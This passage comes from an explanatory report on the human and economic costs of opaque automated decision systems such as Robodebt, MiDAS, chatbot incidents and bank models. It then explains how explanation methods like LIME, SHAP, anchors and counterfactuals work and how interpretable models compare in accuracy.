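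This calculation was simple enough that anyone who saw it could have spotted the error, so it was opaque only because Centrelink withheld its reasons. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that the first letters were unclear, left out the number of the scheme's helpline and did not properly explain that the agency would average a person's income if they failed to respond. Some people had to track down payslips from several years earlier. Deanna Amato took the government to court over a demand for more than A$2,700, and when Centrelink recalculated her debt, it came to A$1.48.

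Knowing about the averaging did not always help. Some people challenged it before a tribunal and won, but the tribunal did not publish those decisions, and the government did not appeal them to a court that could have settled the matter for everyone. The government's own lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method might not be lawful, but the government did not accept that averaging alone could not prove a debt until Amato's case in November 2019.

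In its 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who took their own lives after the government pursued them for debts, and was confident that there had been other such deaths. Other witnesses described anxiety, shame and a lasting distrust of the government.

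The Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. Under a settlement approved in 2021, the government refunded what it had collected, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. The scheme was meant to save money, but by the royal commission's figures, which predate the 2025 agreement, it cost about A$971 million and saved about A$406 million.

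### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software compared unemployed people's reports to the agency with their employers' reports, and treated mismatches as possible fraud. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a whole period when they had worked for only part of it.

MiDAS then sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire that did not identify the mismatch. It asked, for example, whether they had intentionally given false information. The questionnaire often went to an online account they had stopped checching after finding work. Anyone who did not answer within about ten days could automatically get a finding of fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the disputed benefit. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $5,000 could owe $25,000 before interest, and the state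 could take it from their wages and tax refunds.

Michigan later reviewed the fraud findings made between 2013 and 2015. It found that 85% of the about 40,000 findings the software made alone were wrong, as were 44% of the about 22,600 in which staff had some part. The 93% figure often cited for MiDAS comes from an earlier, partial review. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure exactly how much staff helped. But 44% is a very high error rate, and staff who see only a mismatch may know little more than the person they are accusing.

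A specific notice would have made a large difference if it had reached the person accused. Many mismatches had innocent causes, such as the week in which an employer recorded a payment, and the accused person could often explain them.

Michigan held no inquiry comparable to Australia's royal commission, so most of what we know about the harm to people comes from lawsuits and news reports, which describe bankruptcies and lost homes. The state refunded about $21 million. In 2022, after Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that people could sue the state for damages, the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action. A judge gave the settlement final approval in 2024.

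Michigan's $20 million would come to about $450 for each of the roughly 44,000 wrong findings, while a recognized Dutch victim received about €40,400 on average. The harm to Michigan residents was not a hundred times smaller. Government payouts depend heavily on courts and political pressure, so these totals are a poor guide to people's losses.

### What deployers lose

For companies, the evidence comes mainly from collections of news reports. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents and selected 68 in which a chatbot or similar system had caused trouble for the organization using it. They classified each incident by the kind of damage that mattered most to that organization.

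Damage to reputation was the main harm in almost 90% of the incidents. About a fifth of these cases were severe, and in those the company often took the system offline. Legal liability was the main harm in just over 10% of incidents, and financial loss in only two. In one of those two, Google's Bard chatbot got a fact wrong in a promotional video, and the market value of Google's parent company, Alphabet, then fell by $100 billion. Shareholders bore that loss at the time, but share prices can recover, and other news can affect them on the same day.

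Deployers kept the system running unchanged in 69% of the incidents, fixed it in 19% and shut it down completely in 12%.

These percentages don't measure how likely a company is to suffer each kind of damage. Le Jeune and colleagues included only public incidents with enough of the conversation available to study, and they note that this probably inflates the share of damage to reputation. A company that quietly refunds its customers would not appear. The researchers work for Giskard AI, which sells tools for testing AI systems.

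Most of these incidents are not explainability failures. When Microsoft's Tay chatbot denied the Holocaust in 2016, the denial itself damaged the company's reputation. An accurate explanation of how Tay produced it would not have repaired that damage, though it might have helped engineers fix the fault sooner.

US securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about important risks, but their disclosures often omit the kinds of risk involved in AI incidents. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had disclosed before and after them. Half the incidents involved a kind of risk that the company had not disclosed at either point. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to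 the news media or to democratic processes. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

The study counted disclosures and did not estimate costs. Its result also depends on how finely the researchers divided the risks. The share of undisclosed incidents fell from 50% to 26% when they counted a warning about any AI harm as a match. The pattern still makes sense, because the law requires companies to disclose risks that matter to investors, and refusing someone a loan without giving a reason may never cost the lender anything. Low reported costs can therefore leave out losses borne by the people affected.

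Regulators and courts can shift some of the cost back to companies. Uber is appealing an unusually large fine of almost €825 million. The sums are often far smaller. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 because its chatbot had misdescribed the airline's refund rules. Companies also pay for their defense whether or not they win, as UnitedHealth is doing in the nH Predict case.

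### Models that banks and supervisors cannot check

The wider economy could suffer if banks and insurers rely on models they do not understand. Before a bank uses a model for important decisions, independent staff are supposed to check its assumptions, test its predictions and record its limits. Supervisors can then examine their work.

An opaque model makes these checks harder. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, cites a warning from insurance supervisors that a model could underprice risks without anyone noticing. Suppose an insurer's model sets premiums too low for houses on a certain kind of soil. A specialist might notice this immediately if the model is interpretable, but if it is opaque, the insurer may find out only when the claims arrive, after selling thousands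 of underpriced policies.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, lists more problems in its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). It can be hard to tell whether a complex model has found a cause or only a correlation, or whether its performance is getting worse. Outside suppliers add to the difficulty because they may keep their training data secret or change a model without adequate notice. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, about half of UK financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues attribute this to models from other companies.

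Some large banks also use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold to absorb losses. If a model underestimates the risk of the bank's loans, the bank holds too little capital and is more likely to fail in a crisis. The international Basel III rules limit this danger with an "output floor". The bank adds up its assets, giving more weight to riskier ones, and the total it uses must be at least 72.5% of the total produced by a standard formula. If the formula produces €100 billion and the bank's models produce €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion.

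The floor limits the effect of an error even if nobody finds it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing in their own names rather than for the institute, suggest that supervisors could allow complex AI models for this purpose but set a stricter floor. Supervisors could also restrict such models to certain kinds of loans.

### Many firms with the same hidden error

If every lender makes different mistakes, the mistakes partly cancel out. A good borrower refused by one bank can go to another, and a bank that lends too freely may fail alone. Shared models remove some of this protection. If ten banks buy the same model and it underestimates the risk of lending to restaurants, all ten will lend too much to restaurants. When the restaurants start to default, all ten may cut lending at once, which would push more restaurants out of business.

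The FSB warns that common models, data and infrastructure could amplify such herding and worsen market stress. Opacity adds to the danger because a bank may not know that its model shares a weakness with its competitors' models, and a supervisor looking at one bank at a time might not see it either. The Cyber Risk Institute argued in its reply to the FSB's consultation that good practice within individual firms may not be enough to deal with risks to the whole system.

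However, explaining the model might not solve the problem. Ten banks could share a fully interpretable model and still make the same mistake if its data came from years when few restaurants failed. They would have a better chance of noticing the mistake, but supervisors would still need to know how many banks depended on the same supplier. So far the argument rests on reasoning and on experience with other shared systems. Neither paper identifies a financial crisis caused by an opaque AI model.

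### Useful AI left unused

Opacity can also cost a bank money when it rejects a good model because nobody can vouch for it. The FSB finds that banks are adopting AI quickly for fraud detection and internal work but are more cautious about core financial decisions, partly because of concerns about explainability. Several banks, however, already use complex models to decide on credit card and car loan applications.

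One of the FSB's case studies suggests what a bank might miss by being cautious about opaque models. In 2022 a large regional bank used machine learning to find small businesses that were running short of cash. It identified over 95% of the loans that later went bad at least three months before the borrowers had trouble repaying, and over 80% of the borrowers it flagged as at risk avoided default. But there was no comparison group, and some of those businesses would have recovered without the bank's help. A simpler model might also have found most of the businesses at risk.

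Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think supervisors should sometimes accept a model that is not fully explainable if it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. In return, the bank would have to test whether the model gives consistent results, monitor it closely and be ready to switch it off. This is reasonable for a bank's internal risk estimates but less satisfactory for someone refused a mortgage, because knowing that the model gives consistent results will not help her find a mistake in her application.

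How much banks lose by avoiding opaque models depends on how much better those models perform. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge an opposing view, from a 2023 report by Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute, that complex models may not always predict more accurately than interpretable ones.

In a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft, 63% said they would use a black-box model if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable one (Gibson, 2026, *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI*). 92% said that at least one large language model at their institution had been developed or was running outside its formal rules for AI. SAS sells software for managing models and Microsoft sells AI services, so both benefit if banks worry about governance. The survey also measured willingness to use black-box models, not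 actual use. But if the answers are roughly right, the models banks use without checking may be a bigger problem for them than the models they avoid because they are opaque.

### Is there an economy-wide estimate?

There appears to be no credible estimate of what opaque AI costs the economy as a whole. The Financial Stability Institute paper and the FSB report describe how losses could arise but don't estimate their size.

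Adding up the known sums would not give the total cost to the economy, because most fines and compensation payments move money from one party to another. Uber's fine, if it stands, will move money from Uber to the Dutch state, and refunds to Robodebt victims returned money that was theirs. The economy loses when people spend time and effort on work that a clear reason would have made unnecessary, such as redacting thousands of Dutch case files, or when a wrongly accused person can't work. It also loses when a sound business does not get a loan, but few people record those losses.

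An estimate would also have to compare opaque systems with a realistic alternative. Before Robodebt, Centrelink staff checked mismatches by hand, which was slower and more expensive but led to fewer false debts. A bank that gives up an opaque model may go back to a cruder one that refuses more good borrowers. The net cost of opacity could therefore be large in one industry and negative in another.

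## How do explanation methods work?

Developers can add a post-hoc explanation to an opaque model or use an interpretable model instead. Among post-hoc methods, LIME, SHAP and heat maps produce feature attributions, anchors give a rule, and counterfactual explanations describe a change that would have led to a different decision.

To compare explanation methods, suppose a lender's model scores applicants using only their income and missed payments, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 50 points.

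| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 80 | 60 |
| Low income | 70 | 40 |

An applicant with a low income and a missed payment scores 40, so the lender refuses her. A low income alone lowers the score by 10 points, and a missed payment alone lowers it by 20. Those two penalties would leave her with 50 points, which is enough for a loan, but the model takes off another 10 when both occur together. A real model has far too many inputs for a table like this, so each explanation method has to summarize the model's behavior in some other way.

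### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model to the opaque model's behavior around a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a method that works on any model, because it only has to submit inputs and record the outputs. It has four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the case, for example by removing random words from a text.
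2. Run each copy through the opaque model.
3. Give each copy a weight, so that copies close to the original count for more.
4. Fit a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, and present its weights as the explanation.

LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimizes *L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)*. The first term measures how badly *g* matches the opaque model *f*. For each copy *z*, it takes the squared difference between the two models' outputs, *(f(z) − g(z))²*, and multiplies it by the weight *π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)*, where *D* is the copy's distance from the original and *σ* controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The second term, *Ω(g)*, penalizes complexity, for instance by ruling out any explanation with more than ten words.

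The loan example has only four possible cases. If the refused applicant's own case has a weight of 1, each case that differs from hers in one respect ½, and the case that differs in both ¼, the best-fitting sum subtracts about 17 points for low income and 27 for the missed payment. Equal weights would give 15 and 25, while putting almost all the weight near the applicant would give almost 20 and 30. No single setting is correct. The fit is also approximate, since the first set of weights gives the applicant about 41 points instead of 40.

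An approximate explanation can still reveal a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on posts it hadn't been trained on. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The same kind of shortcut made the pneumonia model perform better in its developers' tests than in Indiana.

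LIME works poorly if the model's behavior is complicated even near the case being explained, because no weighted sum will match it. It also sometimes cannot express the real reason. For images, LIME hides patches of the picture instead of words. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", hiding patches will not explain why, because the tone covers the whole picture.

### SHAP

In the 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its contributors. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the idea to models under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The inputs take the place of the contributors, and the method divides the difference between a person's score and a reference score among them.

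The method starts with a reference applicant who has a high income and no missed payments, and who scores 80. It then replaces that applicant's inputs with the refused applicant's, one at a time. The effect of each change depends on the order, so the method tries every order and averages each input's effect.

| Order of changes | Low income | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Income first (80 → 70 → 40) | −10 | −30 |
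| Missed payment first (80 → 60 → 40) | −20 | −20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −15 | −25 |

The two values add up to −40, which is the gap between the applicants. The method splits the extra 10-point penalty equally between the two inputs.

With *n* inputs, the formula for input *i* is

*φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]*

Here *S* is a set of inputs that have already changed, |*S*| is the number of inputs in it, and *v(S)* is the score after those changes. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before input *i*. The second is the effect of changing *i* next. The sum covers every set *S* that does not contain *i*.

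Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only way of dividing a model's output among its inputs that satisfies three conditions. First, the values must add up to the output. Second, a missing input must get a value of zero. Third, if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, its value must not fall. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee the first or third condition.

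But the values are unique only after someone has chosen the reference. If the reference is instead a low-income applicant with no missed payment, who scores 70, the refused applicant's values become 0 for income and −30 for the missed payment, even though the model and the decision haven't changed. Both sets of values are correct, because the first compares her with a well-paid applicant and the second with someone on a similar income. A lender that listed its reasons in order of size would mention income in the first case but not in the second.

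Developers often average over many reference applicants. If half were like the first reference and half like the second, the values would be −7.5 and −27.5.

People can also misread the values as predictions. Income has a value of −15, but the applicant would gain 20 points with a high income, because she would also avoid the penalty for having both problems.

The number of combinations doubles with each added input, so a model with 20 inputs has more than a million. Most users therefore rely on faster versions. Kernel SHAP follows LIME's procedure with different weights. In the loan example, it makes the simple model match the scores of 80 and 40 exactly and the other two as closely as possible, which again gives −15 and −25. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) also describes Tree SHAP, a version for models made of decision trees.

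Most models can't accept a blank input, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from the reference cases. The common versions treat the inputs as unrelated when they do this. They may combine a 19-year-old's age with another person's 30 years of employment and have the model score someone who could not exist. That score then affects the real applicant's explanation.

### Heat maps

For an image, the inputs are pixels, and researchers usually show their importance as colors laid over the picture. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) measured importance by covering one part of an image at a time and recording how the output changed. If covering a dog's face made the score for "dog" drop sharply, the face was important.

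Covering every part of an image in turn is slow. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) instead used gradients, which measure how much the score would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter or darker. A computer can calculate the gradients for all the pixels at once. Researchers call a picture of these gradients a saliency map.

A gradient can be zero even for an input that affected the model's output. Suppose a lender's model adds points for savings up to $10,000 and none beyond that. For an applicant with $20,000, another dollar would add no points, so the gradient is zero even though her savings raised her score.

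Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, fixed this with a method called integrated gradients. It starts from a baseline, such as a completely black image, turns it gradually into the actual image and adds up the gradients along the way:

*IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα*

*F* is the model, *x* is the image, *x′* is the baseline, and *α* goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. As with SHAP, the values add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline, and the baseline affects the result. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets a value of zero because *xᵢ − x′ᵢ* is zero. The map could therefore give no importance to a black object that the model relied on.

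Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when they use the same baseline. For example, suppose a score equals the smaller of two inputs, which are both 0 at the baseline and have actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input because it stays the smaller one as both inputs rise steadily from the baseline to their actual values. Shapley values give each input half the credit because the score stays at zero until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

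*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduces a different kind of heat map, also called Grad-CAM, for convolutional networks, a common type of image model. The later layers of these networks contain feature maps, coarse grids that record where certain patterns occur in the picture. One map might respond to pointed ears and another to wheels.

To explain the label "cat", Grad-CAM first calculates how strongly each feature map affects the score for "cat". The weight of map *k*, *αₖ*, is the average gradient of the score across the map's squares. The method then multiplies each map *Aₖ* by its weight, adds the maps together and sets negative values to zero, which gives *ReLU(Σ αₖAₖ)*. In two well-known networks, the result is a grid of only 14 by 14 squares, which the software stretches over the whole picture. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlights the cat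 when the label is "cat" and the dog when it is "dog", while several earlier methods produced almost the same map for both labels.

A heat map shows which part of the picture mattered but not what the network did with it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) gives an example in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look essentially identical. A radiologist would be suspicious of a bright spot on the metal token at the edge of an X-ray, but a bright spot over a collapsed lung with a chest drain in it would not show whether the network had detected the collapse or the drain.

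### Anchors

A feature attribution for one case can mislead people about another. If a model rates the review "This movie is not bad" as positive, LIME may give the word "not" a positive weight. A reader might then expect "not" to raise the rating of "This movie is not very good", but there it lowers the rating.

Anchors avoid this by stating when they apply. An anchor is an if-then rule that fits the case and almost guarantees the model's output, whatever the other inputs are. For the film review, the anchor is that the text contains both "not" and "bad". In *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin set out the underlying idea that people should be able to predict a model's behavior from its explanation. They developed the current method in *Anchors* (2018).

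A rule's precision is the share of cases fitting the rule that get the same output as the original case. Ribeiro and colleagues required a precision of at least 95%. A rule's coverage is the share of all cases that fit it, and the method selects for wider coverage among precise rules. The method starts with an empty rule and tries adding each possible condition, using altered copies of the case to estimate precision. It keeps the best condition and repeats the process until the estimates give enough confidence that the rule is precise enough.

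For the refused applicant, "low income and a missed payment" is an anchor with 100% precision. "Low income" alone is not normally enough, since low-income applicants without a missed payment get the loan. But if 96% of the low-income applicants in the lender's data had missed a payment, "low income" alone would have a precision of 96% and count as an anchor. A reader of the rule would wrongly conclude that the other 4%, who score 70, had no chance of a loan.

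In a test on data from the Lending Club website, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a model that combined 400 decision trees. In one anchor, a FICO credit score of 649 or less meant a bad loan. In another, a score between 649 and 699 with a loan of $5,400 to $10,000 meant a good one. These rules are easy to apply, but each covers only part of the model's behavior, and people close to the model's dividing line between good and bad loans may get much longer rules.

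### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get the result they wanted. In the paper's example, a lender turns down someone who earns £30,000 and says an income of £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant doesn't need to understand the model, and the lender doesn't have to reveal how it works.

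The refused applicant in the loan example has two counterfactuals. With a high income she would score 60, and without the missed payment she would score 70, so either change would get her the loan. The Shapley values of −15 and −25 do not show this, although it may be what she most wants to know.

Software usually searches for the smallest change that works. Wachter and colleagues look for an altered person *x′* who minimizes

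*λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)*

The first part is small when the altered person's score is close to the target *y′*, and the second is small when the altered person resembles the real person, *x*. The software raises *λ* until the score is close enough to the target.

The result depends on how the method measures distance. A $1,000 change in income should not count as a thousand times larger than one missed payment. The method therefore divides the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ on it, and adds up the results. This also tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs.

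Researchers tested the method on a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, undergraduate grade average and entrance exam score. With a simpler distance measure, the software suggested changing one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, although such averages normally stop at 4. With the improved measure, it kept the average at 2.7 and suggested changing the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9.

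The software also changed the race of both Black students among the five examples to white, which is direct evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

A counterfactual can help the applicant check the decision as well as plan for the next one. If she never missed a payment, she knows which record to dispute. If she did miss one, she can't undo it, and the statement is only useful if the lender also says how long the missed payment will count against her. Rudin objects that the "minimal" change may differ from person to person. One borrower could easily pay off $1,000 of debt, while another couldn't pay it off but could find extra work. Newer software such as DiCE partly addresses this by producing several different counterfactuals.

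### Which methods are in use?

These methods are all eight to 13 years old, and researchers still treat them as standard. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) counted more than 100 explanation methods in 30 surveys published since 2022. About 91% of the methods appeared in fewer than ten surveys. LIME, SHAP, anchors and DiCE were among the few that appeared in ten or more. The count left out methods that work only on certain kinds of model, such as Grad-CAM. It also covers what researchers write about, which may differ from what banks and hospitals use.

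Sovrano and colleagues then scored the methods from 1 to 5 on several qualities. SHAP got the top mark for identifying the inputs that affected the output, at least when the software calculates the values exactly. LIME got a 2. LIME, anchors and DiCE all got a 1 for stability. They rely partly on random copies or starting points, so two similar applicants, or the same applicant on two occasions, can get different explanations. The scores are the researchers' judgments from reading other studies, not new measurements.

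*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes local post-hoc explanations as the most prominent way of explaining individual outputs, but proves that they can reveal very little about complex models.

### Interpretable models

An interpretable model doesn't need a separate explanation. In the loan example, the lender's decisions fit into a decision tree with two questions. The first is whether the applicant has a high income, and if she does, she is approved. If she doesn't, the second is whether she has missed a payment, and she is refused only if she has. This tree gives the right decision in all four cases, and the applicant can follow it herself.

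A scorecard is another simple form. Rudin reproduces one that estimates whether someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years. An algorithm chose its five lines and their points from data, though it looks like something a person drew up by hand. A person gets a point for having at least two prior arrests, for example, and another for being 18 to 24 on release, but loses a point for being 40 or over. Someone released at 20 with two prior arrests, neither for a local ordinance offense, scores 2, which means a 73.1% risk. With the same record, someone released at 45 scores 0, which means a 26.9% risk.

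Additive models allow more detail. They calculate a score as

*score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)*

where *b* is a starting value and each *f* is a curve for one input. A lender can plot the curve for income and see how many points any income earns. To explain one decision, it reads the applicant's points off each curve. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that these explanations are exact, since the points are what the model actually adds up.

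*FlagGAM* (2026) traces additive models to work by Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani in the 1980s. Microsoft researchers developed the best-known modern version, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM). It builds each curve from many small decision trees, so the curve can have sudden steps as well as gradual slopes. Some additive models also include tables for selected pairs of inputs, which the loan example would need to represent the extra 10-point penalty exactly. Caruana and colleagues used this kind of model when they rediscovered the asthma rule in the pneumonia data.

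Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can understand a prediction that depends on hundreds or thousands of inputs, even if they can inspect each input's weight.

### The case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that organizations should stop using post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Her central argument is that an explanation perfectly faithful to an opaque model could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong about some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a person who receives one can't tell whether theirs is wrong.

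This argument is strong for someone who has been refused a loan and needs to know the real reason. It matters less to a developer looking for faults, who can treat an explanation as a clue and check it. With the religious newsgroups, the developers could confirm LIME's explanation by counting how often "Posting" appeared.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 pieces of information. She compares it with a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS produced from data for Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

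- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or
- anyone with more than three prior offenses.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Florida data, the two had similar error rates.

CORELS finds such lists by minimizing the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if doing so cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point.

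The short list also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If they have a 1% chance of entering each of 130 answers incorrectly, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. A judge can also see what the short list leaves out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They might assume that the score already reflects the charge, or not know how much to adjust the score for it.

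An interpretable model can still be unfair. The CORELS list predicts that every man aged 18 to 20 will be arrested, even if he has no criminal record. But he can see that the prediction is based on his age and sex, and his lawyer can argue that these are bad reasons.

Rudin says one reason more organizations don't use interpretable models is that companies can't easily charge for a model made of three rules that anyone could copy. Interpretable models can also take more computing time and expert effort to build. She proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version of the proposal would only require organizations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

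### How much accuracy do interpretable models give up?

Both proposals depend on how the two kinds of model compare in accuracy. Rudin calls it a "myth" that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable. She says there is often no significant difference on tabular data, which has a row for each person and meaningful columns such as income and age. On a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Her team gained more by interpreting the results to find and correct mistakes in the data.

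Recent studies partly support her. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets. The EBM had the highest average AUC, at 0.9188. LightGBM and XGBoost, two popular programs that combine many decision trees into an opaque model, scored 0.9174 and 0.9168. However, 16 of the datasets were artificial, and the EBM did especially well on those. The published averages imply it scored about 0.001 below LightGBM on the 24 real ones. More compact interpretable models scored 0.006 to 0.014 lower than the top three.

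*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) also found almost no difference in accuracy. With one set of survey questions, an EBM had an AUC of 0.8430 and the best opaque model had 0.8440. The EBM scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the opaque model took about 19 minutes.

In other studies, the interpretable model performs worse. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for an opaque model and 0.900 for an additive one. Given 1,000 pairs of borrowers, each with one who repaid and one who did not, the opaque model would rank about 17 more pairs correctly. The paper recommends keeping the opaque model and adding explanations, because on its data the explanations recovered most of what the additive model would have shown. But that result concerns the overall pattern,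 so the explanation for a particular applicant could still be wrong.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) presents a public leaderboard of models tested on 51 real datasets. It rates them on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means a model should win about ten times out of 11. In the original results, the EBM ranked above simple linear models but below well-tuned combinations of trees.

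Since then, tabular foundation models have taken the lead. Developers train these large neural networks in advance, mostly on artificial tables. A lender can then give the network its past cases and a new applicant's details, and get a prediction without further training. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) rates one of these models, TabPFN-3, at 1,729, compared with 1,468 for a tuned version of CatBoost, another tree-based program, and 1,033 for the best linear model. By those ratings, TabPFN-3 should beat CatBoost on about 82% of datasets, and CatBoost should beat the linear model on about 92%. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 99 methods, and pretrained models also held the top places there.

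Elo ratings measure how often a model wins but not by how much. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) also compares each model's error with the best method's on each dataset. On average, the best method's error was 16.1% lower than tuned CatBoost's and 9.0% lower than that of EXAONE-Tabular, a pretrained model. If a model ranked 100 out of 1,000 pairs of borrowers wrongly, reducing its error by 16% would correct 16 of those 100 pairs.

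These newer models are also harder to explain, because their output depends on all the past cases the lender supplies as well as the applicant's details. Some researchers are trying to combine the two approaches. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a pretrained network that produces the curves of an additive model. It also describes methods that explain a prediction by pointing to similar past cases.

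A lender can't tell from these averages how much accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable model. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs were among the best at predicting quantities, such as a price. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower will default, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of the data did not reliably predict which would be most accurate. If a lender tries one interpretable model and finds it less accurate, a different one may do better.

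Calling the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a "myth" is too strong if it means that opaque models never predict better, which Rudin does not claim. On tabular data, using an interpretable model often reduces accuracy only slightly and sometimes not at all, but the newest opaque models have probably widened the gap since she wrote in 2018. A higher AUC may also come partly from patterns that will mislead people when the model is used, which is why the researchers predicting pneumonia deaths chose a less accurate model that they could check. Rudin's weaker proposal makes sense for a lender because it would show how much accuracy the lender would lose on its own data by using an interpretable model.

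### Images and language

Many of the decisions that harm people, including credit scores, tenant screening and benefit claims, are based on tabular data, but X-rays, student essays and Instagram photographs are not tabular. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that almost no interpretable rule-based system is suitable for images or text, because they have too many inputs. Even a 100 by 100 pixel image has 10,000 inputs. A curve showing how the score changes with the brightness of pixel 4,312 would be easy to read but meaningless, since that pixel could be part of a lung in one X-ray and a shoulder in the next.

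Rudin accepts that neural networks have large advantages for images, and that interpretability is much harder to define for them. But she argues that developers can build some interpretability into the network. One approach classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of known examples. A bird's wing might count toward a species because it resembles the wing in a particular training photograph. A person can compare the two wings and judge whether the match is sensible. But the calculation that made the network treat them as similar is still opaque, so the network is less interpretable than a scorecard.

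Language poses the same difficulty, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. An additive model that counts words can be enough to sort simple messages, but it would treat "the landlord sued the tenant" and "the tenant sued the landlord" as identical. A language model can distinguish them and write out reasons for its answer, but those reasons may not describe how it reached the answer. A hospital reading X-rays or a company moderating posts therefore usually has to choose between using an opaque model with post-hoc explanations and having people do the work.

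## Are the explanations true, and can they show that a decision was wrong?

Someone who receives a post-hoc explanation of a refusal may want to learn how the model works, or to get the decision reversed. Researchers have known for years that different methods can explain the same refusal in conflicting ways, and that a lender can manipulate the explanation. Studies from 2026 raise the more basic problem that even an honest and exactly calculated explanation may reveal almost nothing about how a complex model treats other cases, and is often the wrong kind of evidence for an appeal.

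### Explanations that disagree

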